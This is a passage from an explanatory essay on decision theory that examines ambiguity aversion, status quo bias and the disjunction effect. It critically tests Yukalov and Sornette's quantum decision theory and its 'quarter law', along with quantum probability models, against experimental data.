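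But people might hold on to an option for reasons unrelated to unknown odds. For example, they might expect to regret exchanging a gamble that then wins. This can happen even when the odds are known, as with an ordinary lottery ticket, whereas Bewley's kind of indecision requires ambiguity.

In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, which the first section mentioned under its Spanish title, Sautua (2017) tested regret and indecision against each other as explanations for inertia. Participants chose between two simple gambles for real money, one of which was the status quo, and Sautua varied the conditions between groups to isolate each cause. Sautua found the two causes equally important and, in a 2016 version of the paper, described the inertia as "quite large".

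This supports Bewley's explanation but limits its scope. If indecision about unknown odds accounts for only half of the inertia that the two causes produce, much of it would remain even if everyone knew the odds. The experiment also measured how often people kept one gamble instead of switching to another, so it is evidence for attachment to the status quo. People who kept their gamble still had money at stake on an uncertain result, so staying would not have made someone who simply disliked uncertainty any safer.

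In a companion experiment by Sautua (2016), more people spread their money over several gambles when the odds were ambiguous than when they were known. This resembles the hedging in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, in which mixing two ambiguous bets can cancel out some of the ambiguity. However, the extra hedging came from participants who stuck with a status quo gamble when they couldn't spread their money. Sautua argues that the major theories of choice under ambiguity can't account for this combination. The worst-case rule explains the hedging but not the attachment to the status quo.

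Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl designed choices in which certain patterns of answers would fit incomplete preferences but no theory in which people can always rank their options. About half of their participants answered this way. The researchers conclude that mistakes, anticipated regret and a tendency to misjudge known probabilities can't explain the pattern, which persisted when they changed the prize for the ambiguous bet. If they are right, Bewley's model might describe about half of people and would be a poor basis for a rule about everyone.

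*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, an experiment by Amnon Maltz and Giorgia Romagnoli, is harder to reconcile with the model. They found a bias towards the status quo when one option was ambiguous and the other wasn't, whichever one was the status quo. They found no bias when both options were ambiguous or neither was.

Bewley's model predicts the opposite, that people will stay put when both options are ambiguous. Suppose a person holds a bet on one unknown urn and could swap it for the same bet on another. She thinks her chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6 for each. Swapping could lower her chance by as much as 0.3, so she should stay. If the other bet had a known chance of 0.45, swapping could lower her chance by only 0.15, so she should, if anything, have less reason to stay. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that people may stay put because the options are unlike each other.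 That would also fit the weak bias that Xiao and colleagues found in choices between cars that differed only in colour.

### Ambiguity and when to invest

Option value can make it worthwhile to postpone an irreversible investment even if the odds are known. If the odds are ambiguous, the investor may want to wait longer or act sooner.

Take a project that costs 100 and will prove to be worth 160 or 80. The investor can start now or wait a year until she knows which. Starting now earns an extra 12 during the year. If she waits, she will invest only if the project is worth 160. Leaving interest aside and writing *p* for the chance that it is worth 160, she gets on average:

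Investing now: 160*p* + 80 × (1 − *p*) − 100 + 12 = 80*p* − 8

Waiting: (160 − 100) × *p* = 60*p*

If she knows that *p* is 0.5, investing now is worth 32 and waiting is worth 30, so she invests. If she thinks *p* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and follows the worst-case rule, she values both options at *p* = 0.3. Investing now is then worth 16 and waiting is worth 18, so she waits.

More risk would also make her wait, but for a different reason. If the odds were known to be even and the project would be worth 180 or 60, investing now would still be worth 32, but waiting would be worth 0.5 × 80 = 40. The wider spread raises the value of the opportunity, whereas ambiguity lowers it from 32 to 18. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) found this kind of contrast in a general model in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, which they published in 2007. They show that more ambiguity makes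 the opportunity to invest less valuable to a firm that isn't fully confident in its own probabilities.

Ambiguity has the opposite effect, making the investor act sooner, if it mainly concerns what will happen while she waits. Suppose she can take a certain profit of 30 now or wait for a chance to make 70, with nothing if the chance doesn't come. If she knows the odds are even, waiting is worth 35 on average, so she waits. If she knows only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, waiting is worth 0.3 × 70 = 21 in the worst case, so she takes the 30 if she decides by the worst case.

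| Opportunity | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Project worth 160 or 80, known even odds | **32** | 30 |
| Project worth 180 or 60, known even odds | 32 | **40** |
| Project worth 160 or 80, chance of 160 between 0.3 and 0.7 | 16 | **18** |
| 30 now or a known even chance of 70 later | 30 | **35** |
| 30 now or a chance of 70 later, between 0.3 and 0.7 | **30** | 21 |

*Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2011) gives the general rule that ambiguity can delay a decision or speed it up, depending on whether the payoffs from continuing to wait are more or less ambiguous than the payoffs from stopping. The paper applies this rule to firms deciding whether to invest and whether to leave a market.

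In a 2004 version of the paper, Miao and Wang show that someone with extreme aversion to ambiguity may do best to invest as soon as a project is worth more than it costs, a rule that ignores the value of waiting. The last row of the table shows why. If the investor thought the chance of making 70 could be as low as 0, waiting would be worth nothing in the worst case, and she would accept any certain profit now.

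These results are theoretical and concern people who follow the worst-case rule consistently, but they show that we can't predict a person's willingness to wait from her dislike of unknown odds alone. We also need to know which option the unknown odds affect.

### Known odds in the two-step gamble

The students in the two-step gamble knew that the coin was fair. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model and in Bewley's, ambiguity matters only if a person considers more than one probability, and the students had only one to consider. In Bewley's theory, every probability distribution in a person's set gives the same probability to an event whose probability is known. Ellsberg also expected people to follow Savage's axioms fairly closely when a die throw or coin toss decides the result.

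With only one probability, both models become ordinary expected utility, which implies the sure-thing principle. Aversion to unknown probabilities therefore can't explain why many students violated the principle in 1992.

A coin that has already landed out of sight may feel ambiguous, or students may have doubted that it was fair. Suppose a student thinks her chance of having won the first toss is between 0.3 and 0.6. If she refuses the second bet, her average result is between −10 and 80, as in the earlier example. The second bet adds 50 on average, so accepting it raises the range to between 40 and 130. Accepting is better by 50 whatever her chance of having won, so she accepts under either model.

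The same argument works for students who value money differently. Like Savage's businessman, a student who would rather play after either result doesn't need to estimate the odds, so she should play under Bewley's rule. She should also play under the worst-case rule, because an option that is better under every probability also has a better worst case.

This matters more for the holiday problem, where the odds are unknown because nobody told the students how likely they were to pass. Suppose again that, for a student, going to Hawaii is better than staying at home by 4 units after a pass and by 2 after a fail. Going is then better by at least 2 units on average, whatever her chance of passing, so she has no reason to pay $5 to wait under either model. Ambiguity could matter to a student who would go only if she had passed, because the lowest chance of passing she considers possible may be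 too low to justify booking. But she already had a good reason to wait for her result, even without ambiguity.

Aversion to ambiguity can lead people to violate the sure-thing principle in other problems, such as the three-colour urn. Suppose someone who follows the worst-case rule is choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". If she learned that the ball wasn't yellow, she would want "red or yellow", because at least a third of the remaining balls are red, while there may be no black ones. If she learned that it was yellow, she wouldn't care, because both bets would win. Yet if she isn't told whether the ball is yellow, she chooses "black or yellow", which has a known 60 in 90 chance of winning.

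She can reverse her choice because learning that the ball isn't yellow leaves her with another unknown, the number of black balls, but in the holiday problem the result settles everything the student is uncertain about.

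## How does quantum decision theory put a number on the reluctance to act?

Most accounts of the disjunction effect predict only its direction. Yukalov and Sornette also predict its size. In *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, they split the probability *p* that people choose an option into two parts:

*p* = *f* + *q*

In quantum decision theory, the utility factor *f* is the share of people who would choose an option if only its usefulness mattered. The attraction factor *q* adjusts that share up or down for the option's emotional appeal. Its typical size is estimated at 0.25, and it is negative for acting under uncertainty and positive for staying passive. So if 64% of people on average would play a second gamble when they know how the first one went, about 39% should play when they don't know.

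### Adding arrows instead of probabilities

A student in the two-step gamble can play again after a win or after a loss. The coin is fair, and 69% of students play again after a win and 59% after a loss, so the probabilities of these two routes are 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345 and 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.295. By the law of total probability, *f* is their sum, 0.64.

When a particle can reach a place by two routes, quantum physicists represent each route by an arrow whose squared length is the probability of that route alone. To combine the routes, they lay the arrows end to end and square the distance from the start of the first to the tip of the second. Arrows that point the same way give more than the sum of the two probabilities, and arrows that point in opposite directions cancel. This effect, called interference, produces the light and dark bands that appear when light passes through two narrow slits.

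Yukalov and Sornette apply this rule to the student's two routes. If Δ is the angle between the arrows, ordinary geometry gives

*p*(play) = 0.345 + 0.295 + 2 × √(0.345 × 0.295) × cos Δ = 0.64 + 0.638 × cos Δ.

The last term, *q*, is zero when the arrows are at right angles, and then the law of total probability holds. In the experiment, 36% of students played, which requires an angle of about 116° (cos Δ = −0.44).

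Yukalov and Sornette don't claim that the brain is a quantum object. They compare their method to differential equations, which mathematicians first developed to describe the motion of planets and now use for many other things. Feelings and half-conscious hunches are hard to measure, so Yukalov and Sornette use the arrows to represent their combined effect without describing each one.

The arrows alone hardly restrict what people might do. Refusing has its own formula and angle, and together the two formulas allow any share of players from 28% to almost 100%. Other quantum models use whichever angle reproduces the result. For example, *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (2016) uses an angle of 121.9° for the holiday problem. Yukalov and Sornette write that fitting interference to particular experiments in this way "would have no scientific value",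 so they need rules that give the sign and size of *q* in advance.

### Which option loses

The alternation rule says that the attraction factors of all the options add up to zero. People must choose one option or another, so the *p*'s add up to 1. The *f*'s also add up to 1, so the *q*'s have to cancel. If not knowing the result lowers the probability of playing by 28 points, it must raise the probability of refusing by the same amount.

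Yukalov and Sornette prove this as a theorem and say that the disjunction effect can't be explained without it. But the rule would hold whatever the reason people depart from *f*, and it doesn't determine which option gains.

In quantum decision theory, the sign of *q* comes from uncertainty aversion, meaning a general reluctance to act while something is unknown. Playing therefore has a negative *q* and refusing has a positive one. The assumption is based on people's preference for known odds and on the idea that uncertainty makes people too frightened to act. A preference for known odds can't explain a refusal to bet on a fair coin, because the odds are known.

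The mathematics doesn't distinguish a passive option from an active one, so whoever applies the theory has to decide which option counts as passive. Yukalov and Sornette (2009), in *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory*, write that "inaction is actually an action" and quote warnings from risk management about the danger of doing nothing. The decision is easy in the original gamble. If the second bet went ahead by default, cancelling would be the action, and the theory would presumably predict that more people play when they don't know the first result.

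### Where the quarter comes from

Yukalov and Sornette derive the size of *q* in two ways and call the result the quarter law. Yukalov later added a third derivation. All three replace something unknown with its average.

**Averaging inside the square root.** For a choice with two uncertain routes, the interference formula is

size of *q* = 2 × (size of cos Δ) × √[P(play after a win) × P(win) × P(play after a loss) × P(loss)].

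Without any other information, the size of cos Δ could be anything from 0 to 1, so they take its average, ½. They do the same for each of the four probabilities, which gives

2 × ½ × √(½ × ½ × ½ × ½) = ¼.

The mistake is that the average of a square root isn't the square root of the average. If a number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its average is ½ and the square root of that is 0.71, but the average of its square roots is ½. If we keep the same assumptions and average the square roots themselves, each of the two chances of playing contributes 2/3. The chances of winning and losing have to add up to 1, so together they contribute the average of √[*x*(1 − *x*)] for *x* between 0 and 1, which is π/8, or about 0.39. The result is

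2 × ½ × (2/3)² × π/8 ≈ 0.17.

If we also use the fact that the coin is fair, the last factor is ½ instead of π/8 and the result is 0.22. The derivation therefore supports a value somewhat below a quarter.

It also conflicts with the alternation rule in the cases that matter. With cos Δ at a size of ½ and the observed rates, *q* is −0.32 for playing and +0.18 for refusing, which don't cancel. Yukalov and Sornette recognise that the size of cos Δ has to be smaller for playing than for refusing in such problems, but they keep the quarter they got by setting both to ½.

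They also treat the size of *q* as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and consider two extreme possibilities. Either it is always 0, or it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which makes its average ½. The midpoint between the two averages, 0 and ½, is ¼.

The answer depends on which extremes we pick. If we add the possibility that the size is always 1, the average of the three cases is ½. In the gamble, *q* can't be as large as 1, because 64% can't fall by more than 64 points.

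Yukalov's 2023 review estimates *q* by taking the middle of its allowed range. Because *p* must lie between 0 and 1, a negative *q* lies between −*f* and 0, and a positive *q* between 0 and 1 − *f*. If we know nothing about *f*, its average is ½, so the middle of the range is on average −¼ for a negative *q* and +¼ for a positive *q*.

But in the gamble and the holiday problem we do know *f*, because the theory needs it to make a prediction. The middle of the range for a negative *q* is then −*f*/2, so uncertainty should halve the share of people who act. That predicts 32% for the gamble and 28% for the holiday, fairly close to the 36% and 32% that Tversky and Shafir observed. The same method fails badly for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it predicts that 55% of players will cooperate when they don't know the other's move, but 37% did.

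A quarter could still be right. Yukalov describes it as a "non-informative prior", an estimate to use when we know nothing else. It is a reasonable guess about the typical size of an unknown effect, but the derivations give little reason to trust it over 0.17 or 0.3, so we have to judge it by its predictions.

### The gamble and the holiday

The theory's best results are for the two 1992 experiments it was meant to explain. Yukalov and Sornette assume that students were equally likely to pass or fail the exam.

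Gamble: *f* = 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.64, so *p* = 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. Observed: 0.36.

Holiday: *f* = 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.555, so *p* = 0.555 − 0.25 = 0.305. Observed: 0.32.

Both predictions are within three points of the results. The formula has no parameter fitted to those results, which makes its accuracy more impressive than that of a model with a free angle. The assumption about exam results hardly matters, since *f* must lie between 0.54 and 0.57 whatever the pass rate.

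However, they knew the results when they proposed the formula, and the experiments were too small to estimate *q* precisely. With 98 students, chance could easily move the 36% by nine or ten points. A *q* of −0.22 would have fitted the gamble result about as well as −0.25, and the holiday result is compatible even with −0.17.

### Does the quarter law predict other gambles?

By 2011, other researchers had repeated the two-step gamble. Yukalov and Sornette say Kühberger's team helped rule out rival explanations, and they list Lambdin and Burdsal's study among those that found violations of the sure-thing principle. They don't compare their prediction with the rates in either study. The table makes that comparison for both studies and for others.

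| Study | *f* | Predicted | Observed | Actual *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same 98 people | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| Tversky and Shafir, three groups | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| Tversky and Shafir, player ahead whatever happened | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.73 | +0.01 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, average | 0.595 | 0.345 | 0.48 | −0.115 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.41 | −0.13 |
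| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random mix | 0.555 | 0.305 | 0.60 | +0.045 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 0.665 | 0.415 | 0.67 | +0.005 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 0.615 | 0.365 | 0.70 | +0.085 |

The Lambdin and Burdsal row uses the rates from Moreira and Wichert. With the other published rates for that study, the prediction is 0.31 and the observed value is 0.38, so the error is smaller.

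The quarter law is accurate for the original gamble but predicts too few players in every replication. In the three smaller replications, the observed share is roughly midway between *f* and the prediction. For Broekaert's participants, *f* alone is far more accurate than the prediction, which is off by 26 to 34 points.

The version in which the player was sure to finish ahead is an even clearer problem for the quarter law, because it comes from the same researchers as the original result. The law again implies a *q* of about −0.25, but the observed value was almost zero. Yukalov and Sornette could say that a player who can't finish behind has nothing to fear, but that would make *q* depend on possible losses, and their rule is based only on uncertainty.

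They generally explain errors like these by saying that *q* varies between people, and for the same person at different times, so they predict only the typical behaviour of a large group. That doesn't help much here, because two of Broekaert's groups had more than 400 people each and the errors in the replications are all in the same direction. Aerts and colleagues can reproduce Kühberger's rates with a quantum model, but only because it lets the angle differ between data sets.

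### The holiday problem had three answers

Yukalov and Sornette's success with the holiday problem depends on counting the students who paid $5 to hold the offer as having refused it.

In his 2023 review, Yukalov gives a rule for more than two options, but he doesn't apply it to this problem. He assumes that *q* falls in equal steps from the most attractive option to the least, and that its average size is still ¼. With three options, the values are +3/8, 0 and −3/8, since (3/8 + 0 + 3/8) ÷ 3 = ¼. To use the rule, we have to rank the options by attractiveness. Buying is presumably the least attractive under uncertainty, but either of the others could be the most attractive.

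| Answer | *f* | Predicted if paying to wait is most attractive | Predicted if refusing is most attractive | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.555 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Refuse | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.515 | 0.07 |
| Pay $5 to wait | 0.305 | 0.68 | 0.305 | 0.61 |

If paying is the most attractive answer, the predictions are in the right order, but the predicted share of buyers is only 18%, 14 points too low. If refusing is the most attractive, the theory predicts that about half the students will turn the holiday down, when hardly any did. Refusing better fits the image of a frightened rabbit, but the rule that "passive waiting" is attractive doesn't determine which of the two ranks higher.

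### A different principle for each problem

The theory needs a separate reason to explain why people cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they don't know the other player's move. Yukalov calls this reason the "propensity for cooperation". He argues that humans evolved in groups whose members depended on one another, so most people find betrayal unattractive. Cooperation then gets a *q* of +¼:

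*f* = 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.095, so *p* = 0.095 + 0.25 = 0.345. Observed: 0.37.

The number is again close, but uncertainty aversion can't determine the sign of *q* because the game has no passive option. An attraction to cooperation should also affect players who know that the other player has cooperated, but only 16% of them cooperated.

Yukalov calculates the utility factor *f* by averaging how often people chose an option when they knew the other player's move. Those choices were partly emotional, but he defines *f* as the share of people who would choose an option on rational grounds. He says that rational players would always defect, so by his definition *f* for cooperation should be 0.

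The quarter law is also less accurate in replications of the game. It predicts 37.5% cooperation for Busemeyer's players, against an observed 34%; 45.5% for Li and Taplin's, against 28%; 30% for Hristova and Grinberg's, against 12%; and 50% for Xin's, against 36%.

Yukalov and Sornette also apply uncertainty aversion to the conjunction fallacy. Many people who read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in protests, judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a 1990 experiment by Eldar Shafir and two colleagues, students judged 14 such pairs of traits that didn't seem to go together. On average, they gave the single trait a probability of 0.22 and the combination 0.346.

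Yukalov and Sornette assume that *f* for the single trait is ½, so *q* is 0.22 − 0.5 = −0.28, again close to a quarter in magnitude. But the traits included being a bicycle racer and a bird watcher, and clearly fewer than half of all people race bicycles. If a sensible estimate were 10%, *q* would be +0.12, which has the wrong sign. The agreement with the quarter law comes from the choice of ½. Judging a trait unlikely is also not a form of inaction.

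They do draw from this the testable prediction that any problem that produces the conjunction fallacy should also produce a disjunction effect. They knew of no experiment that had looked for both at once.

### Tests on lotteries

The theory's supporters have also tested the quarter law on choices between lotteries. Much of the data came from other researchers' experiments, but Yukalov and his colleagues did most of the analysis, so the tests are only partly independent.

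For lotteries, Yukalov calculates *f* from the average payoffs instead of from people's choices. If both averages are positive, *f* for a lottery is its average payoff divided by the sum of the two averages. To decide which lottery is more attractive, he calculates a "quality" for each by multiplying every payoff by 30 raised to the power of its probability and adding the results. The lottery with the higher quality gets +¼ and the other gets −¼. The 30 comes from an assumption about when people switch from a 75% chance of a prize to a 7.5% chance of a prize ten times as big.

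For example, a gamble pays 2.5 with a 33% chance, 2.4 with a 66% chance and otherwise nothing, while the alternative is a certain payment of 2.4. The average payoffs are nearly equal, so *f* is about 0.5 for each. The certain payment has a quality of 72, compared with 30.3 for the gamble, so the theory predicts that 75% of people will take it. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiment, 82% did.

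Across 18 of their problems, the rule predicted the majority's choice every time, which is a real success. The average size of *q* was 0.27, and individual values ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, but the average is less informative. When two lotteries are equally good on average, *f* is 0.5, so *q* is the majority's share minus 0.5. It must therefore lie between 0 and 0.5, and the midpoint is 0.25. An average of 0.27 means the average majority was 77%, which could happen for many reasons.

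*Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* (2018) notes that Kahneman and Tversky also chose these problems because people's answers contradicted the standard theory. The paper studied 14 of the problems. It made the typical size of *q* depend on the share of problems in which the two options were hard to tell apart, which was nine out of 14, instead of fixing it at a quarter.

A larger test used lotteries that Ryan Murphy and Robert ten Brincke had given to 142 people twice, two weeks apart. According to *Quantification of emotions in decision making* (2022), the average size of *q* was 0.22. Yukalov gives the same figure for lotteries with gains only, losses only, and both.

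However, he left out every pair of lotteries for which people's choices were within 0.1 of *f* both times, because he considered such small gaps noise. This raises the average gap. If the gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, for example, the exclusion would raise their average from 0.15 to 0.2. Yukalov and Yukalova (2026) repeat the 0.22 figure for the same 67 pairs in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks* without mentioning the exclusion.

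*Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* (2016) looked at choices between a certain payment and a risky one. In the 224 decision tasks where *f* was 0.5, *q* for the risky option was −0.29, so people chose it about 21% of the time. This is a better test of direction because the theory predicted that people would choose the risky option less often. But the odds were known and people had to choose one of the two options, so the result shows a dislike of risk, not a preference for waiting.

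The lottery rule also contradicts the theory's explanation of the two-step gamble. Counting both bets, a student who doesn't know the first result wins $100 on average if she plays again and $50 if she refuses, so *f* for playing is 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67. The quality formula gives about 1,016 for playing and 548 for refusing, so playing is more attractive and gets +¼. The rule therefore predicts that 92% will play, but only 36% did. Yukalov warns that the quality formula may work less well when the utility factors are far apart, as they are here. Even so, the theory gives opposite answers depending on whether we treat the gamble as a lottery or as a case of uncertainty aversion.

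Other researchers have kept *p* = *f* + *q* but replaced the quarter with a formula whose parameters they fit to the data. Yukalov reports that some of these versions predicted choices better than leading psychological models, and that one also beat several machine-learning methods. These results show that a flexible correction to *f* can be useful, but they don't support the quarter law. In one of the fitted formulas, *q* is zero when the two options are equally good, but Yukalov points out that Kahneman and Tversky's results require a large *q* in that case.

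### Dropping the quantum account

Yukalov has kept the same formula but changed his view of the quantum mathematics over time. In 2009, Yukalov and Sornette aimed to describe human decisions in quantum language and to design "thinking quantum systems" for artificial intelligence. In *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* (2020), Yukalov still called quantum techniques a very convenient tool for describing human decisions, but stressed that the people making them need not be quantum devices.

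In his 2023 review, Yukalov argues that quantum formulas are unnecessary because the brain is a classical object, one that ordinary physics can describe, so a classical theory must be able to describe what it does. He points out that a truck is made of atoms that obey quantum theory, but nobody uses quantum theory to explain how a truck works. He now regards the use of quantum formulas instead of simpler classical ones as "merely a matter of fashion".

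He therefore assumes what he and Sornette had derived. His axioms are that the probabilities of choosing the options add up to 1, that *p* equals *f* when emotions have no influence, and that *p* is the sum of *f* and *q*.

This makes the theory much simpler, but it no longer explains why *q* appears only when the outcome is unknown. With arrows, there is interference when a choice has several uncertain routes and none when the student knows which route she is on. In the new version, every option carries emotions, and a student who has just won $200 or lost $100 presumably has feelings about playing again. Yukalov still treats these students' choices as purely rational and uses them to calculate *f*, but the axioms don't justify this.

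The review is about how to build an artificial intelligence that imitates typical human choices, emotions included. Its rules amount to a short procedure:

1. Calculate *f* for each option from its expected utility or another measure of value.
2. If the options are lotteries, rank their attractiveness with the quality formula. If they are described in words, rank them with stored principles such as uncertainty aversion and the propensity for cooperation.
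3. Add or subtract ¼ if there are two options, or use the stepped values if there are more.
4. Treat the result as the probability of choosing each option, setting it to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

A program that followed these rules, with uncertainty aversion as its principle for the gamble, would refuse the second bet about 61% of the time when it didn't know the first result. That is close to the refusal rate among the students in 1992, but well above the 30% to 40% among Broekaert's online participants.

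Yukalov and Yukalova go further in their September 2026 paper. They reject the claim that thinking is a quantum process and argue that quantum models of it contain many parameters that nobody can determine independently. They consider it senseless to fit those parameters to an experiment and then use them to explain the same experiment. Sornette, who developed the original theory with Yukalov, is not an author of this paper.

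They keep *p* = *f* + *q* and the quarter law, and offer new reasons for adding the two parts. They say that psychologists generally describe emotion and reasoning as acting additively, and that the two take place largely in different parts of the brain. They also argue that *p* has to equal *f* when *q* is zero, which rules out *p* = *f* × *q*. But *p* = *f* × (1 + *q*) also meets that condition, and it would make the effect of emotion proportional to how useful the option is. Processes in different parts of the brain don't necessarily have additive effects either.

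The paper's main addition is a model of people learning about each other's choices. Each person's *q* shrinks as she gathers information from the others, at a rate that depends on how long she remembers it. In the worked example, people choose between a certain prize and a lottery that is better on average. At first, 67% of one group take the certain prize, which is the sum of *f* (0.418) and *q* (+0.25). If this group has long memories and doesn't imitate a second group with short memories, its *q* usually falls to zero, and the share taking the certain prize falls to about 42%.

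Yukalov and Yukalova don't apply the model to the disjunction effect, but an experiment could test it there. Players who don't know their first result could see what others in the same position chose, and then choose again several times. If an emotional reaction to not knowing causes the reluctance, the share who play should rise from about 39% towards 64%, even though nobody has learned how the first coin landed.

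## Do the results require a non-classical theory of probability?

Yukalov has given up the quantum formulas, but other researchers argue that ordinary probability theory can't describe the 1992 results. In the two-step gamble, 69% of students played again after a win, 59% after a loss, and 36% without knowing the first result. Since 36% can't be a weighted average of 69% and 59%, the law of total probability seems to fail. That law is a theorem, so if people's choices don't obey it, we seem to need a different theory of probability to describe them.

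Aerts and colleagues also argue that ordinary probability describes ignorance of existing facts, and that answers people form on the spot may need quantum probability. If 21 out of 100 people say they smoke, the 21% describes a fact that existed before anyone asked. If 31 out of 100 say they support nuclear energy, some of them may have had no opinion until they heard the question. But a coin has no result until somebody tosses it, and ordinary probability describes coin tosses well. The case for a new theory therefore rests mainly on the observed frequencies.

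### Quantum models of belief and action

*Quantum dynamics of human decision-making* (Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend, 2006) compares quantum models with Markov models, in which a system is always in one definite state and jumps at random between states. In one example, a photon can reach a detector through either of two channels. When physicists watch the channels, the photon takes the first with probability *p* and then reaches the detector with probability 1 − *p*, or takes the second with probability 1 − *p* and then reaches the detector with probability *p*. In a Markov model, its total chance of reaching the detector is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), or 42% if *p* is 0.3. But when nobody watches the channels, no photon reaches the detector. In quantum theory, the unwatched photon is in a superposition, a state that combines both channels without being in either, and the contributions of the two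 routes cancel.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues credit this paper with the idea that the gamble result is a similar kind of interference, in which the student who doesn't know her first result corresponds to the unwatched photon. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) addressed the disjunction effect itself.

Pothos and Busemeyer (2009), in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, developed the idea into a model of how people think before they choose. In their model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's state of mind has four parts, one for each combination of what she believes the opponent will do and what she intends to do.

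1. A player who doesn't know the opponent's move starts with equal weight on all four combinations. If she learns that the opponent defected, the two combinations in which the opponent cooperates drop out.
2. As she thinks, the payoffs shift weight towards the move that earns her more.
3. At the same time, wishful thinking brings her beliefs into line with her intentions. If she is leaning towards cooperating, she comes to expect the opponent to cooperate too.
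4. After a fixed time she decides, and her chance of defecting depends on the weight on the two combinations in which she defects.

In the gamble, the beliefs are about whether the player won the first bet, and wishful thinking makes a player who plans to play again believe that she won.

Pothos and Busemeyer built a Markov version and a quantum version of this model. In the Markov version the weights are probabilities. A player who doesn't know the opponent's move starts exactly halfway between a player who knows that the opponent defected and one who knows that the opponent cooperated. The same thinking process then acts on all three, and she is still halfway between the other two at the end. Her chance of defecting therefore has to be the average of theirs, however strong the payoffs and the wishful thinking are.

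In the quantum version the weights are amplitudes, like the lengths and directions of the arrows in Yukalov and Sornette's theory. The state of the player who doesn't know is still a combination of the other two players' states, but squaring the combined amplitudes to get her chance of defecting adds an interference term. Pothos and Busemeyer proved that this term is zero if only the payoffs affect her thinking, so the model also needs wishful thinking to produce interference.

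With suitable strengths for the payoffs and the wishful thinking, the model gives rates of 68%, 58% and 37% for the gamble, against actual rates of 69%, 59% and 36%. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives defection rates of 81%, 65% and 57%, against averages of 84%, 66% and 55% across several studies. These are good fits, but Pothos and Busemeyer adjusted these two strengths separately for each problem, to match only three rates each time. They also had to choose when the player decides, because in the quantum version her inclination swings back and forth for as long as she thinks. They chose the first peak, which they put at about two seconds.

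### What interference can and can't reproduce

The interference formula is short if the player gives both moves equal weight. If *a* is the cooperation rate when people know that the opponent cooperated and *b* is the rate when they know that he defected, then

cooperation when the move is unknown = ½*a* + ½*b* + √(*a* × *b*) × cos Δ,

where Δ is the angle between the two arrows. In Pothos and Busemeyer's averages, *a* is 0.34 and *b* is 0.16, so the formula gives 0.25 + 0.233 × cos Δ. The observed 45% requires a cosine of 0.86, or an angle of about 31°.

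The formula can't account for the original experiment by Shafir and Tversky, however, where *a* was 0.16 and *b* was 0.03. With these values it gives 0.095 + 0.069 × cos Δ, which can't exceed 16.4% because a cosine can't be larger than 1. In the experiment, 37% of choices were cooperative. Changing the weights on the opponent's moves raises the limit to at most *a* + *b*, which is 19%. *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* relies on the same kind of interference, so the attraction factor of +0.25 that its theory needs for cooperation in this game is too large to be an interference term.

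The 19% is also the most cooperation the disjunction law allows if everyone obeys the sure-thing principle, so the formula can't reproduce any set of group rates that would prove somebody broke the principle. Pothos and Busemeyer could fit the Prisoner's Dilemma data because they used an average over several studies, including Croson's guessing experiment. That average falls within the formula's limits, but the original result doesn't.

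If the angle were always the same, researchers could use the formula to predict the unknown rate from the known ones. *Brainwave Phase Stability* reports an earlier finding that the angle was 107°, give or take 7°, in all the two-step gambles that had been run. The original gamble requires about 116°, only slightly outside this range. But matching the results of the three groups in Broekaert's experiments who answered every version at the original stakes requires angles between 82° and 90°, so the angle isn't constant.

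### Does the effect break a law of probability?

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens argue that the results violate no law of probability, because the experiments involve two sets of probabilities, one for people who learn the result and one for people who don't. A student who doesn't know her result can't base her choice on it, so we should expect 36% to play among both those who won and those who lost. Among students who learn their result, 69% of winners and 59% of losers play, which averages to 64%. The law of total probability holds in both groups, and seems to fail only if we combine the 36% from one with the 69% and 59% from the other. Combining them would be legitimate if telling people the result didn't change how many play overall, but probability theory doesn't imply this. Similarly, the share of people who carry an umbrella on days when it rains isn't the share who would carry one after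 hearing that it was going to rain.

This reply is convincing. It also answers the proof in Yukalov and Sornette's paper that anyone who breaks the sure-thing principle breaks classical probability, since the proof uses a single set of probabilities. Broekaert and colleagues, who include Busemeyer and Pothos, concede part of the point, explaining that by a "violation" of the law they mean the failure of a prediction derived from it.

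The individual violations reported in 1992 remain despite the reply, but a person can violate the sure-thing principle even when every probability in the problem is classical.

Tversky and Shafir's own explanation of the gamble uses prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Tversky, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Tversky and Shafir suggested that students who don't know the first result leave it out and judge the second bet by itself. As an invented example, suppose that a gain of *x* dollars is worth √*x* to a student and a loss of *x* dollars is worth −2√*x*.

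| First result | Value of playing again | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | ½√400 + ½√100 = 15 | √200 ≈ 14.1 | Play |
| Lost $100 | ½√100 − ½ × 2√200 ≈ −9.1 | −2√100 = −20 | Play |
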